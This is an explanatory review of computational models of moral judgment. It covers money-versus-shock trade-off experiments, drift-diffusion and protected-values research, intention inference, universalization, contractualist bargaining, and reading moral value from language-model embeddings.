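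Medical Xpress' *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014) describes an experiment with 80 pairs of adults. Each pair had a decider and a receiver, and neither knew who the other was. The researchers matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold. Deciders then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, each involving at most 20 shocks and £20. The shocks were for the decider in half of the choices and for the receiver in the other half, but the decider always got the money. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices. Deciders knew that nobody would find out what they had chosen, so fear for their reputation probably doesn't explain the results.

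On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the receiver. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the receiver. In the model, 30p corresponds to a κ of 0.23 and 50p to a κ of 0.33. Crockett and colleagues call this pattern "hyperaltruistic" because theories of altruism usually assume that people value others' welfare no more than their own.

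The formula implies that adding a shock has the same price as removing one, but people asked 10p more to add one, whoever received the shock. A fuller model therefore needs another term, perhaps one for people's reluctance to make things worse.

### When the extra concern for others disappears

The same deciders gave only 20 percent of their winnings to charity. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* similarly reports that participants gave up money to spare a stranger pain but were unwilling to take shocks themselves so that the stranger would gain. A person's κ therefore describes one kind of exchange and is a poor guide to how generous they are in general.

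This trade-off also depends on whether people stand to gain or lose money. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) had 80 people make 240 choices, half of them about losing money, where the more painful option meant a smaller loss. When people stood to gain, κ was higher for a stranger's shocks than for their own, as in the 2014 study. When they stood to lose, there was no detectable difference.

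Loss aversion doesn't explain this well. It would make money matter more regardless of who received the shocks, so κ for the stranger should fall but stay above κ for oneself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people see the gain and loss versions of the task differently. In a second study, 46 people were more likely to describe the task as harming others when they gained money than when they avoided a loss. After a dose of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, they saw the loss version as harming others too, and the extra concern for the stranger returned.

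A high κ for a stranger's shocks could mean that the stranger's pain counts for more, or that money earned through it counts for less. Because κ is an exchange rate, κ alone can't show which is true. Yu and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study that favours the second explanation. In hyperaltruistic people, the dorsal striatum responded less to money earned from another person's shocks than to money earned from their own. No brain area showed a matching difference in its response to pain.

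The results of Zhang and colleagues point to a larger role for pain. They estimated separate weights for money and shocks and found that only the weight on shocks explained the difference between gains and losses. When people stood to gain, those more willing to accept harming some people for a greater good also showed less extra sensitivity to the stranger's shocks, but this willingness was not related to their weight on money. Both mechanisms may operate, and a model with only κ could not distinguish them.

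In the 2014 study, people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to shock the receiver, but also more willing to shock themselves. A low κ for others may therefore come from a general insensitivity to pain, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring character from κ.

### From choices to blame and character

In *Modeling Morality in 3-D*, Yu and colleagues use the same task to study moral decisions, judgments and inferences. People first made their own choices and then rated how blameworthy someone else's were. Blame rose with the extra pain a choice caused and fell with the extra profit it brought. People whose own choices showed more aversion to shocking others also gave more weight to pain and less to profit when they assigned blame. This is better evidence of a link between decisions and judgments than comparing choices about shocks with responses to trolley dilemmas,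 because the choices and the blame ratings here involve the same amounts of pain and profit.

In the imaging study, people made choices in the scanner but never judged anyone. Activity in their lateral prefrontal cortex still tracked the blame that other participants assigned to the harmful option, and was highest when a lot of pain brought a tiny profit. The same region was functionally connected with the part of the striatum that responded less to money earned by harming others. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that moral norms make harmful profit less tempting. The finding is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the prefrontal activity lowers the value of the money.

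The blame model also predicts hypocrisy. If profit excuses harm, and people value their own profits more than other people's, they should blame themselves less than they blame others for the same act. Generous people, who value others' profits more, should be less hypocritical.

To study moral inference, researchers asked people to predict the choices of two strangers, one of whom demanded more than five times as much money per shock as the other. After each prediction, they learned what the stranger had chosen. In the model that fitted best, people hold a belief about the stranger's κ and revise it by

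change in belief ∝ uncertainty × prediction error

The earlier model of stored values used a fixed learning rate, α. This model replaces it with the person's uncertainty, so a surprising choice changes a vague impression more than a firm one. The model accounted for 87 percent of the variation in predictions in the laboratory and 76 percent online. People were less certain about the harsher stranger and revised that opinion more readily, which might make forgiveness easier. They showed no such difference when predicting how many points skilled and unskilled basketball players would score.

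Yu and colleagues acknowledge that using one task throughout may push people to make the same calculation each time. Someone who has just made 150 choices between money and shocks may keep weighing money against shocks when asked about blame. The shared model would be more convincing if κ from this task also predicted blame for acts that involve neither money nor shocks.

### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

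In a 2014 experiment, participants took longer to decide about shocks to another person than about shocks to themselves, and the most altruistic participants took longest. Crockett and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign of deliberation. A drift-diffusion model can help test that interpretation because it predicts response times as well as choices.

In the simplest version, the evidence starts midway between the thresholds for the two options. It drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which grows with the difference in value, while random noise pushes it back and forth. If the thresholds lie at a distance b from the start and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

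P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × b × v))

average time = (b / v) × tanh(b × v)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. With b = 1 and a large difference in value, v = 2, the person picks the better option 98 percent of the time and takes 0.48 units on average. With a small difference, v = 0.5, those figures become 73 percent and 0.92 units. The first formula is the two-option softmax rule in another notation.

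Slow choices therefore have at least two explanations. The options may be close in value, which also makes choices inconsistent, or the person may be cautious and set the thresholds further apart, which makes choices more consistent. Researchers can treat hesitation over a stranger's pain as evidence of extra caution only if they can rule out that the options were close in value.

In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021) used such a model to find out what changes when people follow a peer's example. The 68 participants traded money against real shocks to a stranger, spent 50 trials predicting a peer's choices, and then made their own choices again. The peer had a κ of 0.8 for half the participants and 0.2 for the other half. The participants' average κ rose from 0.44 to 0.52 in the first group and fell from 0.50 to 0.41 in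 the second.

Within a single two-hour session, people who had observed the kinder peer came to give more weight to pain, and those who had observed the harsher one came to give more weight to money. Simple imitation would not have changed these weights. It would have moved the starting point of the evidence towards the peer's usual choice, whatever the amounts, and this may also have happened.

### Psychological Value Theory

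In all of these experiments, researchers estimated people's values from the choices they wanted to explain. With Psychological Value Theory, the psychologist Dale Cohen and colleagues measure values first and then use them to predict choices. American undergraduates rated the worth of various people and objects by comparison with a chimpanzee, which counted as 1,000 points, so something half as valuable would score 500. In the theory, the distribution of ratings for each item represents the noisy value any individual perceives. When two distributions overlap a lot, evidence builds up slowly and people often choose the lower-valued option.

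*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* tests whether the American ratings predict choices in other countries. In each dilemma, one person was about to die, and the participant could save them only by causing another person's death. Each person had one of 23 social roles, such as nun, soldier, judge or thief. The second and third experiments also varied the size of the groups, so a participant might have to choose between 3 nuns and 47 soldiers.

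| Participants analysed | Dilemmas | Variation explained | Bias towards doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 in the UK | Individuals | 88% | 10% |
| 58 in the UK | Groups | 91% | None needed |
| 39 in China | Groups | 93% | 57% |

The bias is a shift in the starting point of the evidence, measured as a percentage of the distance from the midpoint to a threshold. In the simple model above, with b = 1 and v = 0.5, an unbiased person picks the more valuable life 73 percent of the time. With a 57 percent shift towards doing nothing, the same person picks the more valuable life 92 percent of the time if that requires no action, but only 40 percent of the time if it requires intervening. Without the bias, the theory explained just 32 percent of the variation in the Chinese data.

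In the two group experiments, group size explained about a third of the variation in choices but no detectable variation in response times. Participants evidently considered more than the number of lives.

These fits are impressive given that the values came from a different continent, but they are fits to averages. The researchers grouped the dilemmas by how much the two values overlapped and predicted the average choice and response time for each group. They also fitted the bias and the other parameters of the decision process to the new data. An individual who values judges far above nuns would appear as noise. The Chinese students took part online on their own computers, while the British students came to a laboratory, so culture may not account for the whole difference in bias.

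The paper proposes that people's sense of right and wrong develops from these general values. The ratings can't establish which comes first, because someone asked to compare the worth of a rapist and a chimpanzee is probably already making a moral judgment. The participants also had nothing to gain from either death, so the experiments don't show how people weigh such values against their own interests.

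### Whether one common scale is enough

Models with weights assume that people can put money, pain and lives on one scale and trade them against each other. Qu and colleagues defend this view by pointing out that a framework built for choices such as what to eat also describes moral ones. In the peer experiment, the harm-aversion model used one exchange rate per person and correctly predicted 89 percent of participants' initial choices.

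*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* found that the same form of drift-diffusion model fitted both moral and perceptual choices. In these models, evidence builds until it reaches a threshold, but it need not be evidence about value, because people can make a perceptual choice without valuing anything. The shared decision process is therefore weaker support for the view that moral choices depend on value.

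People sometimes refuse to trade at all, which is evidence against the idea that they weigh gain and harm on a common scale. *Protected Values* (1997), by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, describes values that people won't give up for any benefit, especially an economic one. It explains them as rules about actions, such as a rule against causing a species to go extinct, that apply regardless of the consequences.

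*Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2007) describes a related theory by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the acceptability of weighing one good against another depends on the kinds of goods involved. Exchanging a life for money is a "taboo" trade-off, and people condemn someone for even considering it. If a hospital administrator has to choose which of two dying children gets the only available organ, the trade-off is "tragic", and people forgive either choice.

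No value of κ represents such a refusal properly. As κ approaches 1, the price of a shock rises, from £9 at 0.9 to £99 at 0.99, but stays finite. At exactly 1 the person refuses any sum, but the formula then gives money no weight in any choice, so the person would have no preference between £10 and nothing even when neither option involves shocks. To represent an absolute rule, a model has to exclude the forbidden option before it weighs money against shocks.

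A common scale and an absolute rule make different predictions:

| What the researcher does | Common scale | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps raising the payment | The person eventually accepts | The person goes on refusing |
| Doubles the harm | The price goes up | The refusal stays the same |
| Times the answers | Slowest near the person's price | About equally fast at any price |

The shock experiments don't show whether people who refused every offer were following a rule or would have accepted more money, because the offers stopped at £20.

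Research on protected values has tested the second prediction more directly. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) gave 74 students problems such as one about a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half the students stated the largest downstream loss they would accept to open the dam. Those with a protected value for the species named lower numbers, and some people in earlier studies would not accept the loss of even one species to save 20, which looks like a rule against causing extinctions.

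The other students answered yes or no to opening the dam if it meant losing 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. In this format, those with protected values accepted larger losses than the rest, as people would if they cared about the total number of species saved. Bartels and Medin conclude that protected values don't stop people from considering consequences. They think the first format draws attention to whether one may cause harm at all, and the second to the balance of harm and benefit.

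Another possible explanation is that someone who says yes at every level might simply believe in acting, whatever the numbers. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected values: No omission bias and no framing effects*, found that people with protected values about environmental problems more often felt a duty to act than a prohibition on acting. Either rule would make people insensitive to quantity, but the two would push their answers in opposite directions. Tanner and Medin also found that people with strong protected values gave the same answers whether the problem described outcomes positively or negatively, as one would expect if they were following a rule, while others changed their answers.

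Other evidence suggests that the rules are less absolute than people say. In one experiment in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), some people were more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to secure a gain, a distinction that an absolute rule would not allow. Baron and Leshner (2000) assume that people violate their protected values in practice, and say that negotiators sometimes claim to hold such values as a ploy.

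A common scale for gain and harm probably describes how people choose once they accept that a trade-off is necessary. Whether they accept it depends on the goods involved and how the question is worded, so a model needs a separate step for that decision. Response times would help to test this two-step account. A person who refuses by rule should answer just as quickly at £5 as at £5,000, while a person who would agree at some price should slow down as the offer approaches it.

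### What a source of values has to supply

A model that weighs gain against harm needs a source that gives separate magnitudes for how pleasant or painful an outcome is for each person it affects and for how wrong the act is. A single overall score per option is not enough. If a source scores "earning £15 by giving a stranger 10 shocks" at −3, that number already includes somebody's exchange rate between money and pain, and the modeller can't replace it with another person's. Wrongness has to be separate from pain because the same 10 shocks hurt about as much whoever receives them, but choosing them for oneself wrongs nobody. Embeddings have so far struggled to make this separation.

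A model's weights have to come from the people whose choices it is meant to predict. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* applies this principle to conflicts between moral values. Its drift-diffusion model uses each participant's own ranking of those values to define the stronger option, so the same choice can count as correct for one person and an error for another.

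Like β in the softmax rule, κ depends on the units of the values. Someone who wants 50p per shock has a κ of 0.33 if money is measured in pounds, but 0.98 if it is measured in pence. Researchers who take scores from a new source would therefore need to re-estimate κ from choices between options scored by that source.

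## Judging plans by intention, universal adoption and agreement

Two people can do the same thing with the same result and deserve different amounts of blame. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), someone raises a hand and hits a person who has just got up from a chair. Observers may blame the hitter more if the goal was to hit the person than if it was to answer a question. A model that assigns one value to raising a hand and another to the resulting bruise can't capture this difference, because both are the same in the two cases, so it must also represent the purpose of the action.

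Some models assign moral value to a plan as a whole. Others use a social procedure, such as working out what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, or what the people affected would agree to.

### Working backwards from an action

Nobody can see an intention, so observers have to infer it. Inverse planning treats the inference as planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do, while an observer starts from what somebody did and asks which goal would have led to it. Cushman gives the rule as

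P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

A goal is a good explanation of someone's actions if it would probably have produced them and if people often have such a goal. Cushman describes experiments from 2009 in which participants watched a figure walk around obstacles and guessed which of several places it was heading towards. This rule predicted their guesses well.

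Here is how this applies to a moral case, using invented numbers. A trolley is heading for one person, and someone diverts it towards two. Suppose an observer thinks that one person in ten wants as many deaths as possible and would certainly divert the trolley, and that the rest mean well and would divert it only by mistake, 5 percent of the time. The probability of malice is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 percent. If the trolley had been heading for five people and the side track held one, a malicious person would have left the switch alone, so flipping it would be evidence of good will.

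### Which outcomes a plan depends on

Even when we know someone means well, we still have to work out which results of their action they intended. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) does this by representing each dilemma as a network of decisions, events and sources of value, with arrows from causes to effects. The model finds the best plan in the network, removes some of the events and values, and plans again. It classifies the removed part as intended if the best plan changes, and as a side effect if it doesn't.

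In the switch case, saving five people counts as +5 and the death on the side track as −1. The death is a side effect because the person would still flip the switch if it killed no one. Saving the five is intended because the person would have no reason to flip the switch if there were no one to save.

In another version, the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley will reach the five unless it hits the man on the loop. The plan fails without the collision, so the model classes hitting the man as intended. It classes his death as unintended, because the plan would still work if he survived. People find flipping the switch less permissible here than in the ordinary switch case, although the same number of lives are at stake. Pavlovian pruning could also explain this difference.

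The result depends on how the modeller draws the network. If the network has a single event, "the trolley kills the man", the model would classify the death as intended, and the method doesn't determine whether to draw one event or two. The modeller also has to decide that being hit by a trolley counts as harm even if the man lives. That decision is easy to accept here, but similar decisions could change the model's result in other cases.

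The same method applies to plans with several steps. Suppose the trolley is heading for one person, the side track holds five, and a second switch further along leads to an empty track. Someone who flips the first switch sends the trolley toward the five, but the model infers that they plan to flip the second switch too, so that nobody dies. A value attached to the first action alone would not reflect this plan. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to judge the action permissible, but they did not test this case.

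### From intention to permission

To predict whether people will permit an action, the model combines intention with outcomes:

P(permissible) = w × I + (1 − w) × L

I = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (0.3 − p)))

L = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × d))

Here p is the probability that the person intended harm, d is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, and w is the weight on intention, which was 0.8. Suppose someone saves five people but one dies, and observers put the chance of harmful intent at 5 percent. Then I is 0.85, L is 0.77 and the action has an 84 percent chance of seeming permissible. If someone kills five people to save one and observers put the chance of harmful intent at 60 percent, the chance of seeming permissible is 13 percent.

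The experiment used 100 online participants and 11 versions of the switch case, in which a track could hold one, two or five strangers, or the brother of the actor, Hank. Participants said whether flipping the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill or to save, and whether he probably valued all lives equally or only loved ones. The more strangers would die, the less willing they were to let Hank save his brother. When he saved his brother, they inferred that he put loved ones first, which explained his choice without a wish to kill. In the model, a brother counted as much as 30 strangers.

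The model's predictions correlated 0.97 with the average answers, and 0.95 when Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reduced five adjustable parameters to three. These correlations are high, but they come from one track layout and from parameters fitted to the same answers. In these scenarios, intention and outcome also tend to change together, since a person who kills more people than they save usually looks malicious. The loop case separates the two by keeping the number of deaths constant, but the evidence for the model's success there is a qualitative comparison with earlier research.

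A common objection to this kind of evidence is that researchers build the answer into the scenario. Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dynamics*, point out that studies in moral psychology have traditionally told participants what the protagonist was thinking. In Hank's story, participants instead had to work out his intentions from his action. But the researchers still gave the model the causal network and the range of things Hank might want. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) partly address this by modelling how learners infer the weight other people put on each person's interests, so a modeller would not have to supply it.

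The model also leaves open why people mind intended harm more than foreseen harm, which was Ayars's question about stored values. It assigns a weight to intention without explaining where the weight comes from. The weight may also vary, since *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews the conditions under which a wrongdoer's intentions, beliefs and desires affect moral judgment.

### If everyone felt free to do it

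People think some actions are wrong even though they harm nobody and serve an innocent purpose. For example, many people feel obliged to vote, although one person staying at home on election day will almost certainly not change a national result. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people sometimes judge an action by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone can safely feel free to become one because few people want to.

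They tested universalization with threshold problems, in which an action is harmless until too many people do it. In one problem, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three more people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others don't want more fish. In the other version, they would all like to use the hook but have decided against it because they worry about the fish.

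John's hook does no damage in either version, and no local rule forbids it, so models based on actual outcomes or existing rules predict the same judgment for both. The universalization model predicts a difference:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (U(0) − U(n)) + c))

U(n) is everyone's total welfare if n people use the hook, and n is the number who would use it if they felt free to. β controls how much welfare matters, and c is a general leaning towards or against acceptance. Let U be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out. With β = 1.4 and c = −1.15, the model predicts that 76 percent of people accept John's action when nobody else is interested and 44 percent when everyone is. Levine and colleagues found the same percentages among about 600 people, but β and c were chosen to match them, so the model needs a harder test.

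Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that using the hook is wrong, so Levine and colleagues next kept the restraint constant and changed only whether overfishing was possible. When it was, 51 percent accepted John's action, compared with 93 percent when it wasn't. They then varied the number of interested people and set the threshold for danger at either 4 or 10 users. In both versions, acceptance fell most sharply where the number of interested people passed the threshold, and the same values of β and c fitted the results.

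Only 27 percent of participants in that experiment changed their answer depending on the number of interested people. Another 55 percent always accepted John's action and 18 percent always rejected it, so the close fit applies to a minority. Levine and colleagues excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing control questions. Some exclusions were necessary because the test only works on people who believe nobody else will use the hook, but excluding so many makes it harder to say how common universalization is.

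Fairness might explain some of the results too. When the others give up extra fish to protect the lake, John takes advantage of their sacrifice. A separate group was asked why his action was wrong, and 86 percent found "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" convincing, while 56 percent found unfairness convincing. None of the rival models included fairness.

Another experiment tested whose welfare people consider. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died, but acceptance still fell from 71 to 42 percent when the fishermen were also interested in the oil. People therefore considered more than whether John's plan would defeat its own purpose if everyone adopted it, which is how some followers of Kant understand universalization.

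Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker form of the pattern. They were more likely to let a boy take a stone from a path for his collection if no other child wanted one. But among the 180 who heard both versions, 79 percent gave the same answer both times, 14 percent changed their answer as predicted and 6 percent changed it the other way.

### Leaving the queue

Participants learned from the fishing story how many users would destroy the fish, but in everyday life people have to imagine the consequences themselves. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested whether people can do this. Participants watched videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line to get it sooner. The game's 39 maps differed in the number of water sources and how easy they were to reach.

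The researchers simulated all eight characters heading for the water at once to calculate what would happen if everyone felt free to leave. Each character repeatedly planned the shortest route, treating the others as obstacles. Everyone got water quickly on an open map with several wells, but they blocked each other on a map with one narrow path. The simulation's results correlated 0.84 with 50 people's estimates of how much better or worse off everyone would be.

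Another 49 people rated how acceptable it was for the one character to leave the line. In one map, the queue-jumper took a narrow path and reduced the total waiting time, but participants still judged this wrong. This may be because, as the simulation showed, everyone would have been slower if they had all tried it.

Across the maps, a model that combined universalization with four measures of what actually happened correlated 0.89 with the ratings, a modest improvement over 0.84 without universalization. On its own, the actual effect on total waiting time predicted the ratings better (0.73) than universalization did (0.65). People seem to use universalization alongside actual outcomes. Universalization was a significant predictor for 64 percent of participants, and none condemned every case of leaving the line.

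People's estimates of what would happen if everyone left also changed with how things turned out for the one character who left, even on the same map. Some participants may therefore have based their estimates partly on the actual outcome, which makes it harder to separate universalization from reasoning about outcomes.

### What the people affected would agree to

Universalization may be part of a broader way of thinking about what people would agree to. Contractualism is the philosophical view that actions are right if they fit arrangements that the people affected would agree to. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues turn this view into a theory of how people think. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate each case, but that takes too much time and effort, so people use quicker, easier methods that usually give similar answers.

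To describe the ideal, they use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the two people get from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if talks fail. Suppose they have ten tokens to share, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and neither gets anything without a deal. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the product is 0 because the first person gains nothing. Five tokens each produces a total of only $15, but the largest product, 5 × 10 = 50. Experiments have found that people who work together often divide the proceeds in roughly this way and consider it fair.

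People can save effort by agreeing on something more general than a single case. They can also imagine a negotiation, or rely on earlier ones, instead of holding a new one:

| What the agreement covers | Actual negotiation | Imagined negotiation | Earlier agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Two friends split a taxi fare | A hungry worker asks whether a colleague would mind losing a granola bar | A student expects a teacher to excuse lateness again |
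| How much each person's welfare counts | A child complains that a sister got more juice | Someone considers whether a choice would make a friend feel undervalued | Parents divide a cake by the family's usual standard |
| A rule about actions | Fishermen agree on how to share a fishery | John asks what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook | A swimmer applies one pool's rules at another |

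In this theory, rules and the weights people place on others' welfare are both shortcuts to agreement, whereas most theories treat them as competitors. The theory also predicts that people will stop relying on a shortcut and think harder when a situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they expect to gain from a new deal.

Virtual bargaining means imagining a negotiation over a single case. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested it with a story in which someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be reached. A strict property rule forbids this at any price. A calculation of total welfare could allow it however the two split the money, since moving money between them barely changes the total. Virtual bargaining allows it only if the neighbour's share is large enough that they would have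 agreed. This model fitted people's judgments best.

People's own choices also provide some evidence. In games where players can't talk, they often choose the option that benefits everyone most, even when one player could do better by choosing differently. *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* applies virtual bargaining to both decisions and judgments. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins to develop a probabilistic version of the model.

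### Objections to the agreement theory

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) also explains ethical theories as efficient strategies for people with limited time and information, but its ideal is the long-run total of a welfare function rather than agreement. Evidence that people use rules to save effort fits both accounts, so it doesn't establish which ideal the rules approximate. Only cases where agreement and total welfare would lead to different choices, such as the blue house, can distinguish the two accounts.

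The trolley cases are difficult for the agreement theory. If the people involved bargained over a single case, they would not agree to either sacrifice, because the man on the footbridge and the man on the side track would each refuse to die for five strangers. If all six people bargained over a rule before they knew who would stand where, each would have a five in six chance of being saved, and they might well permit both sacrifices. Neither version of the theory explains why most people accept flipping the switch but reject pushing the man.

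A defender could reply that people are applying a rule against pushing others, which is a good rule to agree on in ordinary life. But the theory predicts that people reconsider their rules when the stakes are high and the situation is unusual, and both are true of the footbridge case. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism (2026)* makes the related point that the capacity to compute does not by itself determine which moral process people use.

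Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why people condemn some acts that have no victim, or why many object when a desperate worker accepts terrible pay. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that they underestimate the problem, since people also make moral judgments about animals and future generations, who can't negotiate. Lloyd adds that theories based on rules or consequences can explain more than Levine and colleagues allow. In their reply to such commentaries, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues say that the criticism has helped clarify the theory's limitations.

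### The wallet under each model

The three approaches agree about many ordinary wrongs, so it takes unusual versions of the wallet case to separate them. The table shows what each would predict if a modeller applied it in its simplest form:

| What the finder does | Intention and outcome | Universalization | Agreement about this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cash | Mostly permits it | Condemns it | Condemns it |
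| Throws the wallet in a river out of spite | Condemns it | Condemns it mildly, since few people would want to do this | Condemns it |
| Leaves it on a busy street, certain that someone else will return it | Permits it | Condemns it, since nobody would return it if everyone felt free to walk past | Permits it |
| Returns it after taking out the bus fare | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it |

The intention model's first prediction looks wrong. The finder would keep the cash even if the owner somehow lost nothing, so the owner's loss is a side effect. No lives are at stake, so d is 0. With a 5 percent chance of harmful intent, the 2015 formula gives keeping the cash a 78 percent chance of seeming permissible. The modeller could avoid this by drawing a single event, "the cash passes from the owner to the finder", which the finder does intend. The model would then rate theft as impermissible,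 but only because the modeller had chosen the network that gives the right answer.

The agreement theory has a similar weakness, because its predictions depend on what happens if talks fail. Suppose the wallet is worth £60 to its owner, including £30 in cash, and returning it costs the finder £4 in effort. If the finder would otherwise leave it on the pavement, with a one-in-three chance that somebody else returns it, the owner can expect £20 without a deal. The Nash solution is then a reward of £22, which leaves each of them £18 better off than they would be without a deal. If the finder would otherwise keep the cash and throw away the rest, the reward rises to £47, so threatening to steal more than doubles what the finder receives.

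The theory has to assume that the cash already belongs to the owner to avoid rewarding the threat. Bargaining over a general rule might justify that assumption, since anyone can lose a wallet as easily as find one. Levine and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why people support equal treatment even when one side has more bargaining power. They have not yet tested whether people use universalization to choose rules as well as to judge single acts.

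The busy street is the clearest test of universalization, because leaving the wallet there harms nobody and only universalization counts against it. Researchers could vary how many honest people are likely to pass, how many of them would rather not stop, and whether the owner would mind. *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* combines universalization, virtual bargaining and reasoning about a rule's purpose to explain judgments of queue-jumping. A wallet experiment could also ask some participants what they would do themselves, since the studies of John's hook and the water queue measured only judgments of other people. The experiment would be difficult for any model that gives each description a single score, because "leaving a wallet on the pavement" describes the same act on a busy street and an empty one.

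## Value as a direction in a learned semantic space

In the models described so far, the researcher supplies the values, as sums of money, numbers of shocks or ratings of social roles. This works for a fixed list of items, but people can evaluate almost anything described to them, such as reading a colleague's private letters or bribing a nurse to move a child up a waiting list.

Researchers can't collect ratings for every description of an act in advance. A hundred verbs, a hundred objects and a hundred circumstances make a million descriptions, which would require 40 million ratings at 40 per description. Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has a stored value for an act they have never encountered. Working out the consequences doesn't solve it either, since each consequence still needs a reward.

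*Value as Semantic Embedding* (Leshinskaya and Chakroff, 2023) proposes a framework called value-as-semantics, which represents the value of a state or action within a general semantic embedding learned from text. The paper uses an embedding from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Value is still a quantity, so a planner can add and compare values, but any expression in natural language can now have one. Even if someone has never rated "pocketing the change from a blind man's hat", a good embedding places it near other thefts and gives it a similar score.

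The framework depends on separating value from other attributes, and different kinds of value from each other. A moral score that also rose with sentence length, or with how pleasant the event was, would be a poor measure of morality.

Leshinskaya and Chakroff see the framework as a contribution to a full computational model of human-like planning and moral reasoning. A modeller can use the scores without accepting that view, because an embedding might supply good estimates of what people value even if people arrive at those values in some other way.

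### How to read a score from an embedding

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, describe the method in detail. For moral value it has four steps:

1. Choose phrases for both poles. Cho and colleagues used six for the good pole, including "morally virtuous" and "very conscientious", and six for the bad pole, including "morally wrong" and "without honor".
2. Embed every phrase and average the embeddings at each pole.
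3. Subtract the bad average from the good one. The result is the attribute direction, d.
4. Embed a new sentence and project it onto that direction.

If x is the embedding of the new sentence, then

d = mean(good phrases) − mean(bad phrases)

score(x) = (d · x) / |d|

Dividing by |d|, the length of the direction, stops the score from depending on how far apart the poles happen to be.

As an example, suppose each embedding has two entries. "Morally virtuous" is at (5, 2) and "ethical" is at (3, 4), so the good pole averages (4, 3). "Morally wrong" is at (3, −2) and "unethical" is at (−1, 0), so the bad pole averages (1, −1). The direction from the bad pole to the good pole is (3, 4), with length 5. If "I returned the wallet" is at (3, 2), its score is (3 × 3 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 3.4. If "I kept the cash" is at (4, −1), its score is (3 × 4 − 4 × 1) / 5 = 1.6.

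Both scores are positive, but that doesn't make both acts good. The good pole scores 4.8 and the bad pole −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3. Relative to that midpoint, returning the wallet scores 1.1 and keeping the cash −0.7. The zero point doesn't affect the probability of choosing either act, because the softmax rule uses only the difference between their values. But a model of moral judgment needs a zero point to predict whether people will call a single act wrong. The midpoint is one guess, and a researcher could instead find the score at which people's answers change from "acceptable" to "wrong".

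Subtracting one pole from the other cancels whatever the two have in common. All twelve phrases that Cho and colleagues used are about ethics, for example, so whether a sentence is about ethics should have little effect on its score. But subtraction can't remove other differences between the poles. If the good phrases also sound more pleasant than the bad ones, the direction will partly measure pleasantness.

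The same method works on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Cho and colleagues used 48 pairs of contrasting sentences to find directions in activations. In one pair, the first sentence is about smuggling clean water into a war-torn city and the second is about detonating a nuclear device to cause a tsunami.

### Size, danger and other everyday attributes

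Researchers first used this kind of projection for attributes that have nothing to do with morality. People can compare the same two things in many ways. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested whether word embeddings contain these separate comparisons. To measure size, they drew lines from each of "small", "little" and "tiny" to each of "large", "big" and "huge", averaged the nine lines, and projected the names of animals onto the result.

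They did this for 52 combinations of a category and an attribute, such as animals by size and first names by gender, and had 25 people rate the items in each. The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 were above 0.5. In the median case, the projection put two items in the same order as people did 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

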